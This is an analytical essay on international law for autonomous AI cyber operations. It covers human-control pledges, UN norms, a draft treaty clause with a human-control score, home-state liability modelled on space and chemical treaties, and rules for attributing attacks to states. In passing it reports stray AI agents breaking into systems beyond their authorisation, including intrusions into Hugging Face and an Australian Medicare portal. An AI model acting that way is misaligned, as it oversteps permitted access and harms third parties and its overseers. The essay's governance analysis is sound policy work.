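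China's published account includes no such agreement. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls on both countries to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", but the article does not mention military decisions. Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the pledge would work.

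A written version would have to settle several points that the spoken one leaves open:

- whether a cyber operation counts as military action at all
- whether the pledge covers intelligence agencies and contractors, which do much of the hacking on both sides
- whether a person is "involved" after approving a whole campaign once

For now, either government could run an autonomous intrusion through a civilian spy agency and say, quite plausibly, that it had kept its word.

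### The UN norms and their new forum

A rule for all deploying states would most naturally come from the UN, where governments have discussed the security of information technology since the late 1990s. The 11 voluntary norms of 2015 are part of the framework for responsible state behaviour in cyberspace, along with existing international law, confidence-building measures, and help for countries with weak defences. The General Assembly called on all members to be guided by the norms, and governments have reaffirmed them several times since, but a state does not break international law merely by ignoring one of them.

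Under most of the norms, states should cooperate, protect their own networks or, in one case, not knowingly let others misuse their territory. Two norms restrict a state's own attacks. A state should not attack the official teams that handle cyber emergencies in other countries, and it should not conduct or knowingly support activity, contrary to its legal obligations, that "intentionally damages critical infrastructure" or keeps it from serving the public.

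Both norms apply to an AI agent as much as to a human hacker, but the word "intentionally" leaves a gap. Suppose a government sends an agent to spy on a port, and the agent shuts down the cranes by mistake. The government can say it intended no damage. A red line on autonomous operations would have to cover this case, since unpredictable behaviour is a major reason for having one.

In July 2025 a working group open to all UN members agreed to create a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism, to take over its talks in 2026. The plan provides for regular plenary sessions, two thematic groups, and a review conference every five years. Governments can raise autonomous agents there without first negotiating a new forum, which has taken cyber diplomats years.

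The Global Mechanism decides by consensus, so any government can block a text, including the states with the strongest cyber forces, which would give up the most under a red line. Supporters can answer that a rule without those states would achieve little, and that a text they had all accepted would have real authority. The more likely result is wording vague enough for everyone to sign. A smaller group of governments could adopt a stricter rule outside the UN, but it would bind only that group.

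### The precedent of autonomous weapons

Since 2014, diplomats in Geneva have worked on a similar rule for lethal autonomous weapons, physical weapons that select and attack targets without further human action. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and incendiary weapons. They concern what armed forces may use. A rule would affect manufacturers through their governments' purchases and export rules.

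The convention's members also work by consensus, so one state can block an agreement that all the others support. In 2019 they adopted eleven non-binding guiding principles, including one that humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. In 2023 they told an expert group to prepare elements of a possible agreement and report to the convention's 2026 review conference. Impatient governments took the subject to the General Assembly, where 166 states voted in December 2024 for more consultations and only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against.

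Definitions have caused as much trouble as the voting rule. In April 2018 China declared support for a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. It defined such weapons as, among other things, impossible to stop once started, which would exclude almost any weapon with an off switch. Cyber negotiators could end up with an agreement that covers just as little, so Jiang's shared definition matters more than it might seem to.

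The same convention set a more hopeful precedent in 1995, when its members banned the use and transfer of lasers designed to blind people permanently, before such weapons had become common. The ban was narrow, and few armies thought they needed the weapon. A ban on autonomous attacks against nuclear command systems would be similarly narrow, but a ban on all autonomous cyber operations would be broader and include operations governments have already found uses for.

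Even if the Geneva talks produce a treaty on autonomous weapons, it will probably not cover most hacking. The talks deal with lethal weapons in armed conflict, while most state hacking takes place in peacetime and kills nobody. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons, which requires senior officials to review certain systems before the military develops or fields them, also exempts cyber capabilities.

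### A treaty clause and its exception

Nayak and colleagues have drafted a clause for cyber operations. It would apply to a system that picks its own targets from a set and attacks them without a human approving each attack. A state that authorises such a system would be responsible for harm that the system causes "within the parameters of its deployment authorisation", even if no human took part in any individual targeting decision.

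This is stricter than present law in one respect. An injured state normally has to show that the act was attributable to another state and that it breached an international obligation. As worded, the clause makes the deploying state responsible for the harm itself. In the port example, the government could no longer avoid responsibility by saying that the shutdown was an accident, if the agent had stayed within its authorisation.

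The exception, however, would let a state escape responsibility if it showed that the system scored above a set threshold for human control at deployment and that the harm came from an action outside the system's programmed limits. Present law has no such exception, since a state organ's acts generally count as the state's even when the organ exceeds its authority. The main rule is also limited, because it covers only action within the authorisation. The table shows how the two limits combine when a state's own cyber command deploys the agent.

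| What the agent did | Under the proposed clause | Under the usual reading of present law |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed within its authorisation and its programmed limits | The state is responsible for the harm | The act is the state's |
| Stayed within its authorisation but broke its programmed limits | The state is responsible unless the system had a high enough control score | The act is the state's |
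| Went outside its authorisation | The clause does not apply | The act is the state's |

If a state programs its agent with exactly the limits in the authorisation, the case in the middle row never occurs. Any action that broke the programmed limits would also fall outside the authorisation, and the state would not need a good control score.

If the clause replaced the general rule, it would give states a defence that they lack under present law. This could happen because states can agree special rules that displace the general ones between themselves, and the clause doesn't specify which should prevail. Adding a sentence that preserves the general law of state responsibility would remove most of this risk. A better draft would also make the state responsible for everything its agent does once deployed.

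NotPetya entered through Ukrainian tax software and then spread around the world. Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026) note in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* that no public record shows who authorised it to spread beyond Ukraine. Under the clause, Russia could say that nobody had, and the other countries NotPetya hit could not check, because any authorisation would be a secret document held by the accused state.

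The control score is the other weak point. It combines five marks between 0 and 1, for how well the state understands the system, can predict its actions, can override it, has time to step in, and can audit it afterwards:

Score = 0.25 × understand + 0.25 × predict + 0.30 × override + 0.10 × time + 0.10 × audit

The threshold rises with the chance that a target is civilian. If π is that probability for the target most likely to be civilian, and R is the lowest acceptable ratio of military advantage to civilian harm, then:

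Threshold = 0.70 × π + 0.30 × (1 − 1/R)

With R set at 15, the threshold is 0.875 when π is 0.85, and 0.98 when the target is certainly civilian. Nayak and colleagues scored all eleven past operations between 0.19 and 0.66. They gave a hypothetical, carefully governed defensive system 0.91, which meets the first threshold but not the second. On these numbers, a state whose agent attacked a hospital could not use the exception, which is a point in the clause's favour.

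Nayak and colleagues stress that the weights, threshold settings and scores are illustrative, and that no court has adopted 15 as the ratio. Some of the case scores also rest on doubtful classifications. Volt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign inside American infrastructure, has the highest score of the eleven, but Microsoft's 2023 account described operators typing commands by hand. To check the scoring guide, three copies of a language model scored the same cases separately. All three scored every past operation far below the threshold, but they gave the invented system only 0.80 to 0.82, which is too low to pass. A government's legal defence could therefore depend on who did the scoring.

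A system can also pass on its total score despite a serious flaw. One with full marks on everything else but only 0.60 for override would score 0.88 and pass at the lower threshold. That override score is just above 0.5, the level at which a stop command may not get through during an operation. The paper warns that each score needs checking separately, but the treaty wording requires only the total.

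There is a reasonable argument for some kind of exception, because rewarding good controls gives governments more reason to invest in them and may make governments more willing to sign. Negotiators could keep that incentive by letting good controls reduce the compensation a state owes, while still holding the state responsible for the act.

### Secrecy, rivals and private attackers

Governments hack in secret, so a rule for them may be hard to police. The Tallinn Manual, an influential expert study of how international law applies to cyber operations, treats an attack's origin in government infrastructure as "usually insufficient evidence" that the government was behind it. Malik and colleagues cite this as a reason to require several independent signs that point to the same state. Even investigators who can name the attacker may not know whether a person approved the attack, because the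 evidence would be in the attacker's own logs, which the attacker will not hand over.

Secrecy does not always protect the attacker, since governments or security firms have publicly blamed a state for each of the eleven operations that Nayak and colleagues scored. The difficulty of proving whether a human approved an attack is a good reason to define the red line by its target where possible. If states agreed not to attack nuclear command systems by cyber means at all, outsiders would need to prove only who did it, whereas a ban limited to autonomous agents would also require them to prove autonomy. Neither Sisson nor Jiang proposes a ban that broad, and militaries would resist it, but it is the version that other governments could check most easily.

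Domestic oversight could help in some countries, because legislators may be able to demand records that foreign investigators will never see. Malik and colleagues propose that a government tell a legislative oversight body within 72 hours of authorising an autonomous system for an offensive operation that could affect civilian infrastructure. The body could then hold a closed session to question the technical staff who had reviewed the system. No congressional committee heard in advance about Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges in an operation widely attributed to the United States and Israel.

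Secrecy laws often withhold ongoing operations even from oversight bodies that can see other classified material. Malik and colleagues examined these bodies in six democracies and concluded that at most one could lawfully receive notice of such an operation today. They add that China has no comparable institution. Relying on domestic review would therefore constrain some countries much more than their rivals.

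That imbalance leads to the complaint that no major power will restrain itself first, and the evidence for it is strong. Trump warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, wrote in September that AI "fundamentally transforms the form of military struggle". A government that believed this would be reluctant to give up autonomous attacks in return for a promise it couldn't verify.

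But the narrower proposals require much less than disarmament. Under Sisson's rule, a state keeps its agents and has a person decide when to launch them against the gravest targets. This adds little delay to an offensive operation. GPT-6.2 Astra needed many hours to break into AISI's hardest test network, so even an hour's wait for approval would not have changed much. The state gains something even if its rival never reciprocates, because its own software cannot begin an attack on a nuclear power without an order.

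Speed is a more serious concern in defence, where an agent may have seconds to block an intruder. Nayak and colleagues acknowledge that autonomous defences often lack a real-time override by design, and so do badly on their control score. A treaty could allow automated blocking inside a state's own networks and require a human decision before the defender strikes back at someone else's. That would deal with the exchange Jiang fears, provided the two sides agreed on where defence stops.

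However it is drafted, a rule for deploying states will not cover independent criminal groups, or stray agents like the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face. Nayak and colleagues leave out the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, because a criminal affiliate carried it out and the evidence did not tie it to a state. A government that wants to avoid the rule also has an incentive to let criminal groups attack on its behalf, since it could then argue that the attack was not its own.

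Supporters can fairly reply that the rule deals well with the other half of the problem, attacks by states. It applies when a state deploys its own agent or when its hackers misuse a foreign company's model, even an open-weight one that the developer can no longer monitor. Jiang's hotline would also help somewhat after a company's accident, because the company's home government could call the injured country to explain what had happened. But a rule that binds only deploying states would not require that government to do anything more for the injured country.

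## The case for making home states answer for their companies

A treaty could go further and make the company's home government answer to the injured country. Under this third arrangement, each state would promise to keep its own forces within the red line, to license and supervise the developers under its authority, and to compensate other countries for at least some of the harm those developers cause.

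In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, Koh and Walton (2026) argue that, given technology leaders' own warnings about AI, international legal efforts to regulate it are urgently needed. Harold Koh was the US State Department's chief lawyer from 2009 to 2013, and he explained in a 2012 speech how the United States thought international law applied to cyberspace. Lawyers can draw on earlier agreements in which governments set shared rules for private activity in space, chemicals, armed security and the trade in hacking tools.

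The argument for starting with the home state is that it has powers the injured country lacks. It can search a developer's offices, demand its test results and take a model out of service, as the United States did with its export-control directive against Anthropic. A foreign government whose hospital has lost its records to a stray agent may have no claim against anyone under international law. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally*, written by the non-profit Partnership on AI, notes that accountability for cross-border harm by AI agents "is not a given". A home-state rule would let the injured government claim compensation from the home state, which would then have a financial reason to supervise its developers properly.

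### The space treaties and a radioactive satellite

Space law has the strongest version of home-state responsibility. While negotiating the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the Soviet Union wanted to reserve space for governments, and the United States wanted room for private companies. The compromise, Article VI, lets companies operate in space but makes states "bear international responsibility for national activities" there, including private ones, which need a state's "authorization and continuing supervision".

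Lawyers still disagree about what that responsibility means. The International Institute of Space Law's *Responsibility in Space Law* treats the acts of private bodies as acts of the state. Völkerrechtsblog's *129 words and the weight of worlds* describes a rival reading, on which a state is responsible only for activities that count as its own under the general rules.

If the institute's reading were applied to AI, the United States would answer for an OpenAI agent as if a federal agency had been running it. Under the rival reading, it would be at fault only if it had failed to authorise or supervise the company. The drafters of a treaty on cyber agents would have to choose explicitly between the two, because the injured country's case would be much harder to prove under the second.

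Space law also has a separate liability rule in the 1972 Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects, which makes a launching state "absolutely liable" for damage on the Earth's surface. The injured country must show what the object was and what damage it did, but not that anyone was careless or broke a rule. Any state that launches the object, pays for the launch, or provides the territory or facility counts as a launching state, so a satellite can have several.

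The best-known claim under the convention concerned Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor on board. It broke up over northern Canada in January 1978 and scattered debris across the Northwest Territories, Alberta and Saskatchewan. Canadian teams searched until October, and all but two of the fragments they recovered were radioactive, some at lethal levels.

Japan's space agency, JAXA, hosts the diplomatic papers on its website as *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981). The search and clean-up cost Canada about C$14 million, of which Canada claimed C$6,041,174.70. The Soviet Union paid C$3 million, more than three years after the crash. *After the Fall*, an analysis in the McGill Law Journal, explains that Canada claimed only its extra costs, not the staff and equipment it would have paid for anyway, and that the settlement did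 not expressly acknowledge any legal liability.

Canada had to argue that radioactive debris on empty land was "damage to property", and that the cost of finding it was part of the damage. A country whose ministry had been hacked would have a similar problem, because often nothing is physically broken and most of the cost is for investigators, replacement systems and staff time. An AI treaty would need to define damage to include those costs.

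Canada also complained that Moscow gave no warning of the re-entry and was slow to answer urgent questions about the reactor. Defenders facing a stray agent would similarly need to know within hours which model it was, what tools it had, and whether its developer had stopped it.

In other respects, Cosmos 954 was an easier case than a cyberattack would be. One fragment had Cyrillic lettering, and Soviet officials admitted the satellite was theirs. The satellite also belonged to the Soviet government, so the case doesn't show whether a state would pay as readily for a private company's accident.

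### How the chemical weapons treaty reaches private industry

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires each member state to pass criminal laws that cover companies and the state's nationals abroad. The state itself may never use chemical weapons or help anyone else use them, and it must let inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) into factories on its territory.

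The Chemical Weapons Convention covers chemicals that, like AI, are both dangerous and useful. Chlorine, for example, has killed soldiers but also purifies drinking water. The convention therefore defines a chemical weapon largely by purpose, and it permits a toxic chemical if the type and quantity fit a peaceful use. A cyber treaty could similarly let hospitals and security firms use a powerful hacking model on their own systems while banning its use for attacks.

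Inspection depends on thresholds. For example, a government must declare any plant that makes more than 30 tonnes a year of phosgene, a First World War poison gas that is also used to make plastics. Inspectors may visit sites that make more than 200 tonnes. For AI, the threshold would be based on a model's capability instead of tonnage. Governments would declare each developer with a model above the threshold, and inspectors could repeat some of the developer's tests and check how it stores the model.

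AI models are harder to inspect than chemical factories. Inspectors can weigh phosgene, but they would have to estimate a model's abilities from tests that may miss some of them, and a copy of the model fits on a few hard drives. The Chemical Weapons Convention is probably more useful as a precedent for covering government and private facilities under the same treaty. A rule binding developers would leave a state to police its own laboratories, whereas under a similar treaty for AI, foreign inspectors could ask to see them.

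National courts still decide how far the duty on private persons extends. In 2014 the US Supreme Court overturned the conviction of Carol Anne Bond, a Pennsylvania woman who had spread toxic chemicals on a rival's car, mailbox and doorknob. Prosecutors had charged her under the statute that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the court held that Congress had not meant the statute to cover a purely local crime. The result was sensible, but it shows that a treaty duty applies to companies only to the extent that the national law implementing it does.

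AI has no equivalent of the OPCW. Völkerrechtsblog reports that China became the first major power to formally propose an international AI organisation, in July 2025. *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (Chesterman and Hall, 2026) argues for an international agency so that a handful of companies or powerful states do not decide the technology's direction alone. Governments would find it much easier to create a discussion forum than an agency with the right to enter OpenAI's or DeepSeek's offices.

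### Contractors and hacking tools

The Montreux Document of 2008 deals with private military companies and gives different duties to different states. The Swiss government and the International Committee of the Red Cross led the work. The text creates no new obligations. It restates existing ones and adds recommended practices for three kinds of state:

- The contracting state hires the company. It keeps its own legal obligations when it hands the work to a contractor.
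- The territorial state is where the company operates. It should decide which services to allow and license the companies that provide them.
- The home state is where the company is based. It should consider licensing the company's work abroad and check that the company follows the terms.

For AI, the contracting state would be the government that buys or rents an agent for its operations, and the home state would be the one where the developer is based. The territorial state is harder to identify. A security guard in Baghdad works in the same country as the people he might shoot, but an agent can run on servers in Ireland and attack a company in Japan. Japan cannot license its attackers, so the territorial duties would make more sense for Ireland, which can at least have the servers shut down.

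One government can be both a company's customer and its home state, and that weakened accountability in the most notorious case of the period. In 2007 guards from the American company Blackwater, working under a US government contract, killed 17 Iraqi civilians in Baghdad's Nisour Square. An order from the former occupation authority protected foreign contractors from Iraqi courts. An American jury convicted four of the guards in 2014, and President Trump pardoned them in 2020. Iraq had no say in the trial or the pardons.

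Chatham House, a London think tank, notes that UN experts have been drafting a binding convention on private military and security companies, and that the latest draft includes services provided in cyberspace. The think tank expects agreement to be some way off. But the Montreux Document is evidence that the general idea of home states answering for these companies is acceptable to major powers, because the United States and China were both among its 17 original supporters.

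The Pall Mall Process, which Britain and France started in 2024, covers commercial hacking tools. The UK government's *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (2025) is voluntary and gives recommendations to states as regulators, customers and users of these tools. According to Lawfare, 25 states endorsed the code in April 2025, and Belgium joined later that year.

The code says states should license exports of hacking tools only to a specific user, for a defined lawful purpose. They should consider excluding irresponsible sellers from government contracts. When states use the tools, they should record who authorised each use and let a court, a legislature or another independent body review those uses. The code also warns that AI will probably make such tools more available and harder to regulate.

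The code would fit a specialised hacking agent sold to a police force better than a general-purpose model that writes software, answers homework questions and can also break into networks, because the general-purpose model's developer could not describe one lawful purpose for millions of customers. States also cannot license an open-weight model for export to named users. The process has since moved on to sellers, and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Next Phase of Pall Mall Process Begins on Governance of Hacking Tools* describes a consultation on a second code, for industry.

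### What a combined obligation could say

The following text is an illustration of how these models might fit together for AI cyber agents. No government has proposed it.

1. No state may use an AI agent to cross the red line, or help anyone else to do so.
2. Each state must make it a crime for anyone on its territory, and for its nationals and companies abroad, to use an AI agent in that way.
3. A home state must license every developer whose models pass the agreed capability threshold, supervise it from training onwards, and admit international inspectors. The same applies to the state's own laboratories.
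4. A home state must decide, before release, who may have such a model and on what terms, including whether the developer may publish its parameters.
5. If an agent that a developer is running breaks into a system in another country, the home state must warn that country within 72 hours of finding out. It must pay for the damage, including investigation and repair, even if nobody was at fault.
6. If anyone else uses a developer's model to cross the red line, the state behind the attack must pay. The home state must also pay if it neglected its duties under points 3 and 4 and this made the attack possible.
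7. If several states owe compensation for the same harm, the injured state may claim all of it from any of them. They then divide the cost according to fault.

Points 1 to 3 follow the chemical weapons treaty, and point 4 adapts the Pall Mall export rules. The payment rules come mostly from space law. A break-in is enough for a claim under point 5, even if it was not serious enough to cross the red line. Otherwise, a country could suffer a costly accident and lose its claim in a dispute over definitions.

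| Situation | Who pays the injured country | What the injured country must show |
|---|---|---|
| Stray agent | The developer's home state | Which developer was running the agent, and the damage |
| Misused model | The state behind the attack, and the home state if it neglected its duties | Who was behind the attack, or how supervision failed |
| State's own agent | The deploying state | Who was behind the attack |
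| Criminal user | The home state, but only if it neglected its duties | How supervision failed |

The combined rule improves most on the other two when an agent strays. Under this rule, Australia would have had a claim against the United States after the breach of the Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026, without having to prove that OpenAI had been careless or that Washington had known about the test. The United States could then have recovered the money from OpenAI under the terms of its licence. The rule would not cover a purely domestic accident, such as an American company's agent breaking into another American company's servers, which would remain a matter for American law.

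The home state's liability for misuse depends on fault because liability without fault would be very harsh. In space law, a launching state stays liable for its satellite as long as the satellite exists, even after a sale to a foreign owner. Under the same rule for models, China would have to pay whenever a criminal anywhere misused a Chinese open-weight model, even years after its release. Any government facing that risk would ban open releases. Some supporters of a red line would welcome a ban, but governments ought to decide openly which models are too dangerous to publish, and a liability rule is a poor way to make that decision.

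That choice leaves a gap in the table's last row. If a home state has supervised its developer properly and criminals still misuse the model, the injured country gets nothing from the home state. The state where the criminals live must prosecute them under point 2, and its existing duty of due diligence may require more. If that state never joined the treaty, the injured country is no better off than it is today.

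### Would powerful home states accept liability?

The United States and China have the most to lose from such a rule, because most of the leading developers are American or Chinese. Chatham House lists the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Israel and New Zealand among the states that deny that due diligence is a binding rule of customary international law. A government that rejects a duty to take reasonable steps is very unlikely to agree to pay when its companies were not at fault. Yet Canada argued in its claim over Cosmos 954 that absolute liability for highly dangerous activities had already become a general principle of law.

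The United States, Russia and China have all joined the space liability convention, thereby accepting in principle that they must pay for damage on the ground caused by privately launched objects. The United States shares this cost with private launch companies. A company must carry up to $500 million of insurance against third-party claims, and the law provides for the government to cover a further amount above that. A licence for an AI developer could also require insurance.

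The amounts could be much larger for AI. NotPetya cost its victims more than a thousand times what Canada claimed for the satellite. Claims could also be more frequent, because developers run agents constantly, while rockets launch only a few hundred times a year. No finance ministry would accept unlimited liability for risks this large and frequent, so a realistic treaty would need a cap.

Nuclear liability law offers a model for making home states answer for their companies. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) surveys liability systems for nuclear energy, vaccines and environmental damage, and identifies strict liability and pooled compensation among the features that could carry over to AI. Under the main nuclear treaties, the plant's operator pays first, up to a limit, whether or not it was at fault. Another convention, which the United States ratified in 2008, adds a shared fund to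 which countries with more nuclear capacity contribute more. An AI fund could charge home states according to the computing power their developers use. The paper also warns that rivalry between states hinders the cooperation this would require.

Some scholars think the rivalry is less of an obstacle than it appears. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI development is the rational choice for both countries. In a sequel, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they add that governments can constrain development and deployment in ways outsiders can verify and audit. If they are right, their argument supports licensing and inspection more than liability, because a government that gains from mutual restraint may still refuse to pay for accidents.

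The duties would probably have to come in stages. Washington and Beijing already plan a channel for reporting AI incidents, so a duty to warn an injured country would be a fairly small step. Licensing would come next, and capped compensation last. Space law developed in a similar order, with a general statement of liability in 1967 and detailed rules for claims in 1972.

### Few countries, moving companies and divided blame

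A treaty whose heaviest duties fall on two or three countries can look unfair to them, and it gives each of them something close to a veto. If a hundred governments without a leading developer signed it, very little would change. The veto is a bigger problem than the unequal burden, which is fairly easy to defend because the duties fall on the countries that have control, as they do for countries that launch rockets. Other countries would have some leverage through market access, as the Beijing scientists proposed, but only if enough large economies acted together.

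Every member, including those without AI developers, would still have to restrain its own hackers, prosecute criminals on its territory and act against servers there. New developers may also appear in countries that have none today. Criminal laws and licensing systems take years to set up, which is a reason for those countries to join early.

If only some states impose duties, a developer could move to one that does not. Something similar happens in shipping, where many owners register their vessels in Panama or Liberia but run the business from elsewhere. The Pall Mall code mentions the same danger when it urges states to share good practice to "discourage strategic relocation by irresponsible actors".

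A careful definition of the home state would stop a developer from escaping the rules just by registering in another country. The Montreux Document treats the country where a company is mainly managed as its home state, even if the company is registered elsewhere. Space law goes further by connecting several states to the same launch. Rocket Lab, an American company that launches from New Zealand, needs approval from both governments. An AI treaty could likewise count both the country where a developer's managers work and the country where its main data centres are as home states, so the company would have to move its managers and those data centres to escape.

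Moving everything would be slow and expensive, although a government that wanted an AI industry might pay for it. Chatham House suggests the Financial Action Task Force, which publicly lists countries with weak controls on financial crime, as a possible model for dealing with malicious cyber activity in general. Banks are more suspicious of customers from listed countries. A similar list for AI could lead member countries to restrict chip exports to a haven or keep its models off their markets.

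The last objection is that shared duties let everyone blame someone else. After an attack with a misused model, the deploying state would deny involvement, the home state would say it had supervised properly, and the developer would say the government had approved its safeguards. The injured country could spend years finding out who was right.

The space Liability Convention partly addresses this by letting the victim collect before the blame is settled. When two states' space objects collide and harm a third state, and both are liable, the third state may claim full compensation from either. The two then divide the cost according to fault, or equally if nobody can establish it. Point 7 of the illustration uses this rule.

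Making each responsible state liable for the full loss would work well for an accident with a jointly run agent, but less well for deliberate misuse. Suppose Chinese state hackers misused an American model against a bank in Brazil, and American supervision had been slack. Brazil would claim the full loss from the United States, which is easier to identify and more likely to pay. The United States would then have to recover most of the money from China, which would deny everything. American negotiators would foresee this and could fairly object that an attacker should not be able to make a careless supervisor pay for its attack. Limiting a negligent home state's liability to a fixed share would answer that objection, but Brazil would not recover its full loss.

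A government and its own company can also blame each other. The developer could use its licence as a defence, arguing in court that it had done everything the regulator asked, while the regulator could say that the developer had hidden its worst test results. In cases involving stray agents, this dispute would not affect the injured country, because under point 5 the home state pays first and argues with its company afterwards. It would matter a great deal in cases of misuse, because the foreign claimant would have to prove a failure of supervision from records that both the home state and the developer have reasons to keep secret.

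## When an attack by privately built AI counts as a state's own act

Existing law already makes a government largely responsible when it, or somebody acting for it, uses privately built AI to attack, so there is less need for a new treaty to cover those attacks. When a company's AI agent does harm by accident, the company's home state usually isn't responsible for the attack itself.

The main rules come from the articles on state responsibility drafted by the International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of legal experts. The articles are not a treaty, and the UN General Assembly only "took note" of them in December 2001. But courts and governments accept most of them as stating customary international law, which binds states without a treaty.

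### Attribution and breach

Under Article 2, a state commits an internationally wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. The conduct can be a failure to act.

Either element can exist without the other. When a spy agency copies a foreign ministry's files, the act is clearly the state's, but most lawyers think espionage with little other effect breaks no rule of international law. A criminal gang that blacks out a city does far more harm, but the UN Charter's ban on force binds only states, so the blackout does not breach it unless the gang's conduct is attributable to a state.

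Governments disagree about which cyber operations amount to a breach. Haataja (2024), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force*, goes through the rules that matter most:

- The ban on the use of force. Many states judge a cyber operation by its scale and effects, so one that kills people or destroys equipment would probably count.
- Non-intervention. A state may not coerce another over matters that the other is entitled to decide for itself, such as its political system or foreign policy.
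- Sovereignty. The French and Iranian positions suggest that any unauthorised entry into their systems is a violation. New Zealand thinks that some intrusions are not, and the United Kingdom denies that sovereignty is a separate rule that a state can breach.

So even if the OpenAI agent's entry into the Australian Medicare portal had been attributable to the United States, it might have been unlawful on the French view and lawful on the British one. A clearly defined red line would settle whether the entry was unlawful, but not whose act it was.

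### Officials, authorised firms and people under orders

Article 4 covers a state's organs, such as its army, spy agencies, ministries and courts. Anything they do in an official capacity counts as the state's act. A nominally private body can count as an organ if it depends completely on the state.

Article 5 adds people and companies that domestic law empowers to exercise governmental authority, while they are exercising it. The commission had in mind firms that run prisons, or airlines with some immigration powers. The Tallinn Manual gives the example of a company that the law authorises to carry out an offensive cyber operation against another state.

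Article 7 covers officials who disobey orders. During the Mexican Revolution, Mexican officers tried to extort money from Jean-Baptiste Caire, a Frenchman who ran a boarding house, then took him to their barracks and later killed him. A claims commission held Mexico responsible in 1929 because the men had used their position as officers, whatever their orders were. The state is not responsible if an official acts purely privately, for example by using access to government systems to commit fraud. An injured state can't identify software by its uniform, so it would have to look for other signs of official authority, such as servers that a known military unit uses.

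Article 8 covers private people who act "on the instructions of, or under the direction or control of" a state. Any one of the three is enough. Article 7 does not apply to them, so the state is responsible for a contractor's unauthorised act only if it was incidental to the mission.

All these rules concern the people who carry out an attack, regardless of who wrote their software. If a state's own hackers use a commercial model in breach of its developer's rules, the injured country doesn't need to show that the state controlled the developer, because the hackers are state officials and the model is their tool.

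### How much control is enough

State control matters when the people running the model are outside the government and nobody can prove they had orders. Two international courts have set different standards for it.

In the 1980s the United States supported the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. Nicaragua sued at the International Court of Justice (ICJ), which ruled in 1986 that the contras' abuses would count as American acts only if the United States had effective control of the operations in which the contras committed them. Even a decisive American role in financing, training and equipping the contras, and in selecting their targets, was not enough by itself. The United States was still responsible for its own conduct, including laying mines in Nicaraguan waters and arming the rebels.

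The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia chose a looser test in 1999. Some of the charges against Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb, depended on whether the war in Bosnia was international. The tribunal's appeals judges held that it was if Yugoslavia had overall control of the Bosnian Serb forces. To have overall control, a state had to help organise, coordinate or plan a group's military actions, as well as provide money, weapons and training, but it did not have to order each action. The test applied only to organised groups with a hierarchy. For individuals and loose groups, the judges still required specific instructions or public approval afterwards.

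The ICJ returned to the subject in 2007, when it decided whether Serbia was responsible for the massacre at Srebrenica. Mikanagi (2021) recounts in *Application of the Due Diligence Principle to Cyber Operations* that the court rejected overall control as a test of state responsibility. A state must have given instructions or exercised effective control "in respect of each operation" in which the violations occurred. The court accepted that overall control might still be suitable for deciding whether a war is international. An injured state should therefore expect to face the effective control test.

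Suppose a state pays a private hacking group and gives it access to a company's AI model. Under the Nicaragua test, an intrusion by the group counts as the state's act only if the state ordered that particular intrusion or controlled how it unfolded. The Tallinn Manual describes such control as the ability both to start the parts of an operation and to call them off. Under the Tadić test, it would be enough for the state to support an organised group and regularly help plan its campaigns.

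Defenders of the Tadić test can argue that the ICJ's effective control test rewards states for keeping their distance. A government can fund a group and suggest targets without giving an order that investigators might find. AI agents make this easier, since one person can start many intrusions with a single general instruction. The case for the ICJ's test is that a state should answer only for what it chose to do, and a supporter may not have chosen everything that an armed group does. That is a good reason for caution about holding a state responsible for a massacre by an army of thousands, but it is less convincing when a government helps a ten-person hacking group it sponsors pick targets every month.

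### One attack, five arrangements

Suppose an AI agent gets into the control system of a water utility in country B and burns out its pumps. A private company in country A developed the agent's model. Assume that the damage would breach A's obligations to B if the attack were A's act, so only attribution is in doubt.

| Who runs the agent | Rule | With effective control as the test | If overall control were enough |
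|---|---|---|---|
| A's military, under a commercial licence | Articles 4 and 7 | A's act | Same |
| A contractor on A's orders | Article 8, instructions | A's act | Same |
| A private firm with legal authority to attack | Articles 5 and 7 | A's act | Same |
| A criminal gang with A's money | Article 8, control | Not A's act | A's act only if A also helped to plan, and the gang is organised |
| The developer, by accident | None | Not A's act | Same |

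The military unit is the easiest case. State A would be responsible even if the unit had orders only to look around the network, or if the developer's licence banned military use. State A would also be responsible if the model came from a company in a third country, and that country would not be responsible merely because the company was based there.

With the contractor, much depends on the wording of the order. "Disable the pumps" is clearly enough to make the attack A's act. "Put pressure on B's utilities" is less certain, because the ICJ requires instructions for each operation. James Crawford, who oversaw the final drafting of the articles, however, thought an open-ended instruction could cover anything conceivably within its scope. If the agent spread to a utility in a third country, A would probably be responsible for that too. The Tallinn Manual treats damage from malware that spreads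 this way as incidental to the mission. But if the contractor used its access to steal a business rival's data, the theft would be the contractor's own act.

If the law gives a firm public authority, the state can be responsible for the firm's attack without having ordered it. The Tallinn Manual gives the example of a company that is legally authorised to protect government networks by passive means only, but hacks back at an attacker. The state is responsible because the company was still doing the job the state had given it. A law that merely exempts companies from prosecution for hacking is a harder case, because the commission's commentary requires the law to authorise the conduct as an exercise of public authority, and general permission is not enough. A's responsibility could therefore depend on how it drafts the law, which matters for the US programme for authorised private cyber operations.

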